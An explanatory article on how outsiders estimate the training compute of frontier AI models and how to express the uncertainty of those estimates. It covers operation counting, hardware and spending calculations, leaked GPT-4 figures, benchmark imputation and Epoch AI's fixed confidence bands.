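# How to state the uncertainty in estimates of frontier AI compute and capability

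## What is estimated, and what it means to state its uncertainty

Frontier AI models are the most capable or most compute-intensive models at the time of their release. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often don't disclose how much computation they used to train them, so outsiders estimate it from chip counts, leaks, spending and test scores. Outsiders also have to estimate what the models can do, because any test samples only a small part of that. Both kinds of estimate can be far off. The two ways to warn readers of this are to grade the source and to put an error range around the number.

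### Compute and capability

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The count depends on conventions. Many chips multiply and add in one combined step, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database, counts that step as two FLOP. An analyst who counted it as one would report half the compute for the same run. People also disagree about what to include in the total, such as whether to count the experiments that came before the final run.

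The database covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition is slightly circular for a model whose developer publishes nothing, because whether the model counts as frontier depends on the estimate of its compute.

Forecasters follow compute because models that use more of it have tended to perform better, and because its growth has been regular enough to extrapolate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Regulators also follow it because some rules apply only to models above a set amount of compute, and the number of such models has to be forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP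 by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148). Compute estimates are also one way to estimate a model's cost when its developer doesn't disclose it, as the AI company Writer did. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, quote Writer as spending $7–8 million on its model, about $6 million of it on compute.

Capability is harder to define than compute because it has no natural unit. The oldest way to measure it is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near the maximum, because it can then set only a lower bound on their capability.

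A time horizon converts a model's scores into the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The best-known series of time horizons comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI introduced one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, individual benchmarks were saturating, so no single score could still separate the frontier models. An ECI value is estimated by a statistical fit, so it also has an error, even when every benchmark score used in the fit is correct.

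### What developers disclose

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run, and both met all nine compute indicators. DeepSeek came third with 44%, Google and xAI met 11%, and OpenAI and Anthropic met none. The only compute question that most companies answered was who supplied their computers. AI21 Labs reported 6×10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, the developers that disclose the least about compute probably trained the models that used the most.

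Those scores describe flagship models of May 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar situation in the following months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts (the number of adjustable values inside a model), dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, and US developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this plateau probably understates real growth because the labs with the biggest models stopped reporting.

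Developers who release their models' weights (the parameter values) for anyone to download generally disclose more than closed developers, but their record on compute is poor. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers as a group scored higher than the eight closed ones in every domain, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were still in the bottom half. For *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents behind 41 releases, none of them closed, in a search that ended in August 2026. They looked for a compute figure for the final training run, given to at least one significant digit, and an explanation of how the developer measured or estimated it. None of the 27 releases that included only the weights met that standard. Two of the 14 that also included training code and substantial information about the data did.

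The standard is strict, which matters when interpreting the zero. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Islam and Zaman gave no credit for this figure because Meta did not explain how it arrived at it. But their sample leans towards well-documented models, since a release normally needed a technical report to be included, so reporting across the wider field may well be worse.

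Outsiders can sometimes estimate a missing compute figure, however. Of the same 27 open-weight releases, 23 came with the size of the training data, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. An analyst can use those two numbers to work out roughly how many operations the training took. This explains how Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, could find a compute estimate for all 35 open-weight systems in an audit sample, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had none.

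Sometimes a developer discloses the chips and training time rather than the total compute. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* relays the start-up's account of training the base model for Trinity-Large-Thinking on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips over 33 days, or 67,584 chip-days, for about $20 million. To convert this to FLOP, an analyst needs the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%, so even with an exact chip count and duration, the top of the plausible compute range is about 1.7 times the bottom. For a closed model, an outsider may have to guess the chips and training time as well.

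### Errors that multiply

The Arcee case shows why errors in compute come as factors. The estimate is a product:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

An estimate of training compute is a product of terms such as chip count and training time, so errors in the terms multiply. If only the chip count is wrong, and it is too high by a factor of 2, the estimate is too high by a factor of 2. If the training time is also too high by a factor of 1.5, the estimate is too high by a factor of 3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors add. Analysts therefore treat the error in compute as an error in its logarithm.

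"Within a factor of 3" means between one third of the estimate and three times the estimate. For an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the range is 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 FLOP. This range is symmetric around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale it extends three times as far above the estimate as below it. Writing the uncertainty as "plus or minus 2×10^25" would give the same upper end but a lower end below zero.

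An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48). Whether that is a large error depends on the use. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier grows by a factor of 3 in about eight months and by a factor of 10 in about seventeen. With an estimate good to a factor of 3, one can easily distinguish a 2026 frontier run from a 2023 one, but often cannot rank two rival runs from the same spring.

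A range also needs a probability. If an analyst judges well, about nine in ten of their 90% intervals should contain the true value. Weather forecasters can check their intervals within days, but the true value for an undisclosed model seldom becomes public, so an analyst whose intervals are too narrow may go uncorrected for years.

Time horizons also span several orders of magnitude, so their errors are easiest to give as factors. But benchmark scores run only from 0 to 100%, so "within a factor of 3" would make little sense for a score of 80%.

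How errors combine depends on whether they are independent. Suppose two terms in the product each have a 90% interval of a factor of 2, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, one often partly cancels the other, and the product has a 90% interval of about a factor of 2.7. If the errors always have the same direction and size, nothing cancels and the interval is a factor of 4.

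The same thing happens across models, where it matters more. Random errors make some estimates too high and others too low, so averaging reduces them. With 25 models, each good to a factor of 3, the typical (geometric average) compute of the group would be good to a factor of about 1.25. A shared error affects many estimates in the same direction because they rest on the same assumption or source. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for all 25 models and the truth is 30%, every estimate is a third too high, and so is the average. Adding a hundred more models by the same method would not reduce this error, but it would make the results look more precise.

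### Where a number came from and how far off it may be

A source grade classifies the kind of evidence behind a figure, such as a developer's own publication or a newspaper report citing unnamed staff. An error range is an interval around the figure. Figures with weaker sources often have wider error ranges, so it is easy to use one in place of the other. Epoch AI, for example, gives its GPT-4 estimate a wide range because secondhand reports allow only a rough guess at the hardware and training time.

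Two figures in the same document can also differ widely in uncertainty. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported on a memo that OpenAI had sent to some of its investors, and Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* relayed the contents. OpenAI put its own computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts (companies often measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw) and Anthropic's at the end of that year at 1.4 gigawatts. Any scheme that grades the document has to give both figures the same grade, since both come from a confidential memo reported in the press. But OpenAI can look up its own capacity, while for Anthropic's it was in much the same position as any other well-informed outsider. The first figure may be accurate to a few percent, but the second could easily be off by far more, and Mint's account gives no range for it. OpenAI also had a reason to make the gap look wide, because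 the memo was meant to persuade investors that it was ahead.

An estimate still needs a grade as well as a range. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks to investors in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that Huawei could supply only 16,000 of the 200,000 chips DeepSeek needed to train a frontier model. If the leak is genuine, the 16,000 is probably close to exact, because a buyer knows what a supplier has offered. If somebody garbled or invented it, the true number could be almost anything. A range of a factor of 2 around 16,000 would be too wide for the first case and too narrow for the second. Readers need to know that the figure came from a leak and how precise it would be if the leak is genuine. Other outlets repeating the story would add little evidence, because they would all share any error in the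 leak.

Official figures have different problems. In early December 2026 Anthropic, which had met none of the compute indicators a year before, published a statement about its training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises it as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and attributes this to the company's chief science officer. No outside estimate could have a better source grade. But the figure is an upper limit, with no lower limit beyond the remark that many models used "considerably less", and it covers "most" of the models without naming them.

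Readers disagreed within hours about what the claim meant. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the limit to cover Anthropic's frontier models for the most part, and worried that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would miss models trained with so little compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim was about most of the Claude models of the year. On that reading, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably could have too. The wording allows both readings, so any figure for Opus 5.5 still has to be estimated, and its range will stay wide until Anthropic says which models it meant.

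## The kinds of evidence behind a compute figure

In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI gives the same training compute, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta published the sizes of its model and training data, so the Llama figure can be calculated with one line of multiplication. OpenAI published neither, and Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o a range of 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP. The uncertainty in a compute figure depends on the analyst's method, and there are six main ones.

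### Figures that developers publish

The simplest way to get a compute figure is to copy the developer's. Inflection AI stated the training compute of Inflection-2 when it announced the model, and Epoch AI entered it as 1.0×10^25 FLOP. The analyst has to assume that the developer followed the same counting conventions and included the same phases of training, but there is little other room for error when the developer states a total.

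Developers sometimes give only a comparison with another model, which is less useful. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, so an analyst has to multiply somebody's estimate of it by 40%. Epoch AI's estimate gives 8.4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI entered 1.0×10^25 instead, assuming that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it scored higher on a range of benchmarks. That assumption is shaky, because a developer can get better scores from less compute by training more efficiently. Epoch AI itself concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The lower figure would have left Inflection-2.5 off a list that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

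### Counting operations

If the developer gives no total but does give the size of the model and its training data, an analyst can count the operations. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of them the count is close to:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two steps. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more FLOP. If the developer went through the same data three times, the tokens count three times. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the budget Meta published.

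The formula is a shortcut, which one can check by counting a model's operations layer by layer. Epoch AI did this for the original 2017 transformer, the design that today's language models build on, and got 6.97×10^18 FLOP. That model has 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6×10^18 FLOP, which is 38% too high. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters that only store a list of numbers for each word, which the model looks up without doing any arithmetic with them. Without those parameters, the formula gives 6.8×10^18 FLOP, almost the same as the full count.

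Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which contain several sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The formula uses only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. An analyst who uses the total instead can overestimate compute by a factor of about 8, as the GPT-4 figures below show. Developers usually advertise the total because it is larger, so this is an easy mistake.

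When the developer has published the number of both active parameters and training tokens, the main remaining risk of error is that the token count may not cover all of the training. A published dataset size often describes only pretraining. If the analyst has to guess one of the two numbers, the compute estimate is off by the same factor as the guess.

### Chips, time and speed

The other calculation starts from the hardware and multiplies the chip count, training time, peak speed and utilisation. ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020, is a good example because so much of the answer depends on things OpenAI left out. OpenAI said that it trained the large version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for a day. It did not mention the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips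 calculate faster with fewer bits. In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the analysts assumed the fast 16-bit format, for which Nvidia gives a peak of 125×10^12 FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 0.3:

2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

Other assumptions give quite different answers. The V100 has a peak of about 15.7×10^12 FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

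| Number format | Utilisation | Training compute of ImageGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.3 | 8.1×10^21 FLOP |
| 16-bit | 0.5 | 1.35×10^22 FLOP |
| 32-bit | 0.3 | 1.0×10^21 FLOP |
| 32-bit | 0.5 | 1.7×10^21 FLOP |

The highest figure is 13 times the lowest, though all four start from the same published chip-time. Raising the utilisation to 0.5 increases the estimate by two thirds, while switching to 32-bit cuts it to an eighth. The 16-bit assumption is reasonable here, since a company that pays for 2,500 chip-days has engineers and a motive to use the faster format. It would be less reasonable for a university model. Epoch AI asked a couple of PhD students how they trained their models, and most had made no particular effort to optimise. Epoch AI recommends assuming 32-bit for any model from before 2019.

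The assumptions about number format and utilisation are also connected. A V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only if the network's dimensions suit the chip's fast arithmetic units, so Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, the bottom of its usual 30% to 40% range. Combining a fast format with high utilisation means assuming that everything went well for OpenAI's engineers.

Newer chips bring the same problem in another form. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data centre work, most frontier training runs now probably use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit and about half that in 16-bit. Its data sheet leads with 3.96×10^15, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip zeros in a certain pattern, and training runs generally don't do this. An analyst who used the headline figure for a 16-bit run would get an estimate four times too high.

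Estimators usually assume 30% to 50% utilisation, a convention with some evidence behind it. The actual figures that Epoch AI collected for large runs range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so the usual range is a little too narrow at both ends. Utilisation may also be rising over time. Epoch AI found weak evidence of such a trend in models since 2018, in data it called poor.

Epoch AI did both calculations for a few models whose developers had published enough information, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It prefers counting operations where possible because that does not require a utilisation figure. The factor of 1.7 applies to well-documented models, but for a frontier model the chip count or the training duration is often missing, and analysts use a typical value instead. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman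 and colleagues (2024) used 33 days, the median in their data, when they did not know a run's duration. They considered their chip-hours accurate to within a factor of 3.

### Leaks, and how GPT-4 got its number

Leaks supply the missing inputs for one of these two calculations. The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute.

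In June of that year George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, one of the founders of the machine-learning software PyTorch, backed this up on Twitter. On July 10 the analysts Patel and Wong published a much fuller account for paying subscribers, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which they said they had compiled "from many sources". By the next day people had copied the details onto Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), lists 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them used for each token, with 1.8 trillion parameters in total and 13 trillion training tokens. A repost of the leaked text, *GPT-4 Tokens*, adds that training used about 25,000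 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32% to 36%.

An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312×10^12 FLOP per second. With the middle of each range the calculation is:

25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 s/day × 312×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.34 = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. It estimated this from the training hardware and duration, both of which it knows only from second-hand reports. The leaked text gives 2.15×10^25 FLOP.

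Counting operations gives a similar answer. Training two active experts of 111 billion parameters each on 13 trillion tokens takes 1.7×10^25 FLOP, and the true count would be somewhat higher because every token also passes through some shared parts of the model. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters as active would give 1.4×10^26 FLOP. The total parameter count is not enough to determine the compute. In Hotz's version, eight experts of 220 billion parameters also add up to about 1.8 trillion, but if two of those were active, the same 13 trillion tokens would have taken 3.4×10^25 FLOP, twice the first figure.

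All the inputs to the two calculations come from the same leak and may not be separate facts, so the agreement between the results is not strong evidence that they are right. Somebody who knew the parameters, tokens, chips and duration could have worked out the total and then derived the utilisation from it, in which case the two calculations have to agree. The agreement does show that nobody badly garbled one of the numbers along the way.

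The error in the GPT-4 figure comes from the utilisation, training duration and chip count. The fourth hardware input, peak speed, is public, provided OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, which was the fast format for training on that chip. Utilisation could plausibly have been 25% or 50% rather than 34%, which would move the estimate down by about a quarter or up by about half. GPT-4 is known to have finished training in August 2022, but the start date is second-hand. The chip count has no comparable check. If OpenAI used only half of the 25,000 chips for this run, the true compute was about 1×10^25. The ranges in the leak give 1.9×10^25 to 2.4×10^25, but this assumes the leak is right, and the uncertainty about that is much larger.

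Analysts have since used this figure to calculate others. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If GPT-4 took 4×10^25 FLOP, the site could do about 12. The 40% figure that Inflection AI disclosed depends on the same estimate.

### Inferring compute from test scores

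For some models there is no usable leak either. Benchmark imputation estimates their compute from their scores. Epoch AI does it roughly as follows.

It starts with models whose compute it knows, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4, and collects their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each benchmark it fits a curve of score against compute. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat near 0% and near 100% and steep in the middle. Scores do tend to follow this shape as compute grows, which is also why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sigmoid to place models on a common capability scale. If x is the logarithm of training compute (to base 10), one way to write the curve is:

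score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − m)))

Here m is the point where a model scores 50%, and a is the steepness. To estimate an undisclosed model, the analyst turns the equation around and puts in the score:

x = m + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each benchmark gives its own answer, and Epoch AI takes the median.

The inversion is unreliable near the top of the curve. Suppose a is 2, so that a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50% to 88%. Raising the score from 50% to 51% then increases the compute estimate by about 5%, while raising it from 95% to 96% increases the estimate by about 31%. One percentage point is well within the noise of most tests, and a few errors in the answer key can lower a strong model's score by as much. Frontier models score near the top of most older benchmarks, so the method is most fragile for them.

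Epoch AI used cross-validation to test how accurate the imputation is overall. It left out a model whose compute it knew, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the imputed figure with the known one.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
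| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |

Across all of Epoch AI's tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That's better than one might expect from benchmark scores alone, but there were few tests, and the result depends considerably on which models are in the fit. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family instead of only the largest model, its estimate for that model rose from 2.6×10^25 to 4.6×10^25 FLOP.

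Another problem, which cross-validation cannot fully detect, is that some models are trained more efficiently than others. An imputed figure is the compute that a typical model from the reference set would have needed to get the same scores, so it will be too high for a model trained more efficiently. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V2. Taking the median over many benchmarks doesn't help, because a more efficient model does better on all of them. Efficiency also keeps improving. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older ones trained with the same compute.

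Epoch AI tries to limit the error by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high. It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict. Both reasons for exclusion apply to most frontier models released since then, so this form of benchmark imputation mainly provides figures for 2023 to early 2025.

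Imputing compute from benchmark scores assumes a relationship between the two, so researchers cannot use the imputed figures to study that relationship. If a new model takes 10^25 FLOP to train but, thanks to better methods, scores as well as an older model that took 3×10^25, imputation would put the new model at 3×10^25. A researcher who then plotted scores against compute would find the new model exactly on the old curve and conclude that efficiency had not improved. With many such models in the plot, the curve would look very reliable, but only because imputation places each of them on it. A composite index has the same problem because it is built from the same kind of scores.

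Epoch AI says that such studies should exclude imputed figures, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them out. But some entries are hard to classify. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined imputation with hardware details. For Claude Opus 4, it scaled up from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the list gives an imputed value. A careful researcher would drop these too, but a filter based only on the word "benchmark" might keep them. Excluding models can also leave gaps at the frontier. Denain's comparison omitted much of it because it had no compute estimate for o1 and many other top performers.

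### Spending, chip stocks and data centres

The last way is to begin with the developer's resources. If a developer says what a run cost, the analyst can convert money into chip-hours and then into FLOP:

training compute = (cost of the run ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the money buys 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1×10^25 FLOP in 16-bit at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI listed 3.4×10^25 FLOP, with a plausible range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26, a factor of 9.

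Besides the vagueness of "a few tens", the price used to convert cost into compute is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the same runs both from cloud rental prices and from hardware depreciation plus energy, and the rental estimates were about twice as high on average. An analyst who divides a cost of one kind by a price of the other will therefore be off by about a factor of 2. They checked their estimates against Meta's OPT-175B, which cost $1.98 million based on its training log. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the depreciation method $0.7 million. Dividing the $1.98 million by the price each method uses would therefore give a compute estimate 1.3 or 2.8 times the true figure.

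A company's total spending is much weaker evidence about any single run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024 at $5 billion, using figures from investor documents that journalists had seen. This total is partly a guess, because the documents mentioned $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI took that to mean two years and entered $2 billion. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained that year, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges is about $400 million, or 8% of the $5 billion. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, failed attempts and other models.

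A standard ratio of development compute to final-run compute is an unreliable way to correct for this. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and the general use of Meta's computers, and it evidently doesn't describe a company that has many projects at once. The ratio also changes over time. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its flagship model got smaller.

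Total spending sets an upper limit. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. At $2 per H100-hour and the same speed and utilisation as before, that would pay for about 2.9×10^27 FLOP. This is about six times the largest known training run, so the limit hardly helps in estimating an individual model's compute.

Chip counts have the same weakness. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power capacity to estimate that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its chips' total speed. If all of them worked on one training run for 90 days, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, they could do about 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times the compute of the largest known run. For Google DeepMind, even the stock is unclear. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because Google doesn't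 say how it divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

Evidence about a single data centre can be more informative, since a developer may build one for a particular purpose. Analysts often start with a satellite image. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof, where analysts can count the fans. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, and from that the electrical power of the computers. Dividing this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. An H100 draws 700 watts itself and about 1,450 with that share included, so 100 megawatts of computing equipment would support roughly 69,000 of them. In 90 days of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, they could do 4.2×10^26 FLOP.

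The first part of this chain is surprisingly accurate. Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches a permit document. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The other errors can be much larger, though. Its analysts mistook the type of cooling equipment at one Microsoft building in Wisconsin, so its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

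The later steps are weaker. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying around that time. The user is often unknown too, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent space under secret agreements. Even someone with a perfect count of the chips at a site wouldn't know how many were used in a given run, or for how long.

### Whether the six can be ranked

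The order of these kinds of evidence, from a developer's own total down to guesses from the size of a building, is only partly a ranking. A published total is normally better than a calculation, and counting operations is better than multiplying chips by time when the inputs to both are equally good. They seldom are, and then the order can easily reverse.

For GPT-4.5, evidence from the bottom of the list gave a better estimate. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. For its spending analysis, Epoch AI instead combined rough start and end dates with a cluster size drawn from an outside estimate and its own study of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The midpoints of those ranges, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, give about 2.6×10^26 FLOP, four times the listed figure. Even the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30%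 utilisation together give 9×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI said that it had more evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP total.

The hardware figure is probably the better one. The two figures differ by a factor of 4, which is within the error that benchmark imputation showed in testing. That method should be least accurate for very large runs, because extra compute adds little to a score that is already near the top of the curve. The hardware figure would be as low as 6.4×10^25 only if the cluster size, duration and utilisation were all at or below the bottom of their ranges, or if OpenAI used much of the cluster for something else. The latter is a real possibility, but if the middle estimates are right, the other work would have needed about three quarters of the chips.

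A leak can be more precise than an official statement. OpenAI published the chip-time for ImageGPT, but a reader who doesn't know the format can only place the compute within a factor of 13. The GPT-4 leak, if genuine, gives the compute to within about 15% either way. Whether to prefer the official figure or the leaked one depends on how likely the leak is to be genuine, so no ranking of methods can settle the choice.

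Knowing which input is weakest is therefore more useful than knowing which method the analyst used. When two methods are available, it also makes sense to use both, as long as they don't depend on the same source. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. That agreement is much stronger evidence than the agreement between the two GPT-4 calculations, because the people who reported the site's capacity and the analysts who counted its fans could have been wrong in different ways.

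## Fixed confidence bands and calculated intervals

An analyst who knows which input is weakest can turn that knowledge into a range in two ways. One is to sort estimates into a few classes and give every estimate in a class the same confidence band, such as "within a factor of 10". The other is to put a range on each input and calculate the range of the result. Epoch AI uses fixed bands for its database and calculated intervals in some of its studies. A few models have both, so it is possible to compare the two methods.

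### Epoch AI's three labels

Nearly every model in the database has a confidence label, and Epoch AI defines the labels as 90% intervals:

| Label | Error either way | 90% interval for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 3.2×10^23 to 3.1×10^26 |

The bands widen in even steps on a logarithmic scale, extending about half, one, and one and a half orders of magnitude on each side of the estimate. The top of the Speculative band is nearly 1,000 times its bottom, a difference equal to more than four years of growth at the frontier.

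The label depends on what the analyst had to assume. An entry is Confident if the developer reported the figures directly or reported everything needed to calculate them, such as the chip type, chip count, training time, number format and utilisation. If something is missing, the analyst considers how much it could change the result. Epoch AI still labels an estimate Confident if only the utilisation is guessed, because the usual range for language models is only 0.3 to 0.5. Estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs are typically Speculative, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example.

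The example for the Likely band is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 chip, but they didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast arithmetic units. Epoch AI says these unknowns could change the compute by a factor of 4, which is too much for the Confident band. But the possible error depends on where the analyst puts the estimate. If the analyst assumes the slow format and the developers used the fast one, the estimate is too low by a factor of 4. An estimate halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale would be off by at most a factor of 2 in either direction, so MedBERT could arguably be Confident.

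The labels are older than the intervals. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the study for which the database was created, had no labels and treated all 123 of its models as equally uncertain. To allow for errors, the researchers multiplied each compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose a factor of 2 because their two estimation methods had differed by about that much for a few papers. This range ruled out larger errors, which was more reasonable when developers still published most of the inputs.

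Epoch AI added confidence labels later and at first defined them in words. In its *Epoch Database Guide*, which documents the database as of February 2024, an entry was Confident if the sources reported all the inputs and the analyst made no significant assumptions. It was Likely if the analyst had most of the key information but made some assumptions, and Speculative if the analyst made several assumptions that could be wrong. These labels classified the evidence but didn't indicate how far off the number might be. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the definition in terms of 90% intervals dates from 19 June 2024. The changelog doesn't mention a review of existing entries, so some older labels may still reflect the earlier wording.

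On the database's public page, Epoch AI now leaves out the probability. It states that Confident records "are accurate within a factor of 3x" and describes the other labels the same way, using 30x instead of 31x for one of them. A 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten, but most readers would take this wording to mean that the true value is always in the band. The database has about 1,400 compute figures, so up to 140 could be outside their bands even if every label were perfectly calibrated.

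### Where the fixed bands fit badly

Each label covers three quantities: training compute, parameters and dataset size. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database's fields, the label reflects the most uncertain of the three that have an entry. That is usually compute, so the label is often the one compute would have on its own. The label can be misleading for parameters, because an open-weight model may be labelled Speculative when the length of its training is unknown, even though anyone can count its parameters exactly.

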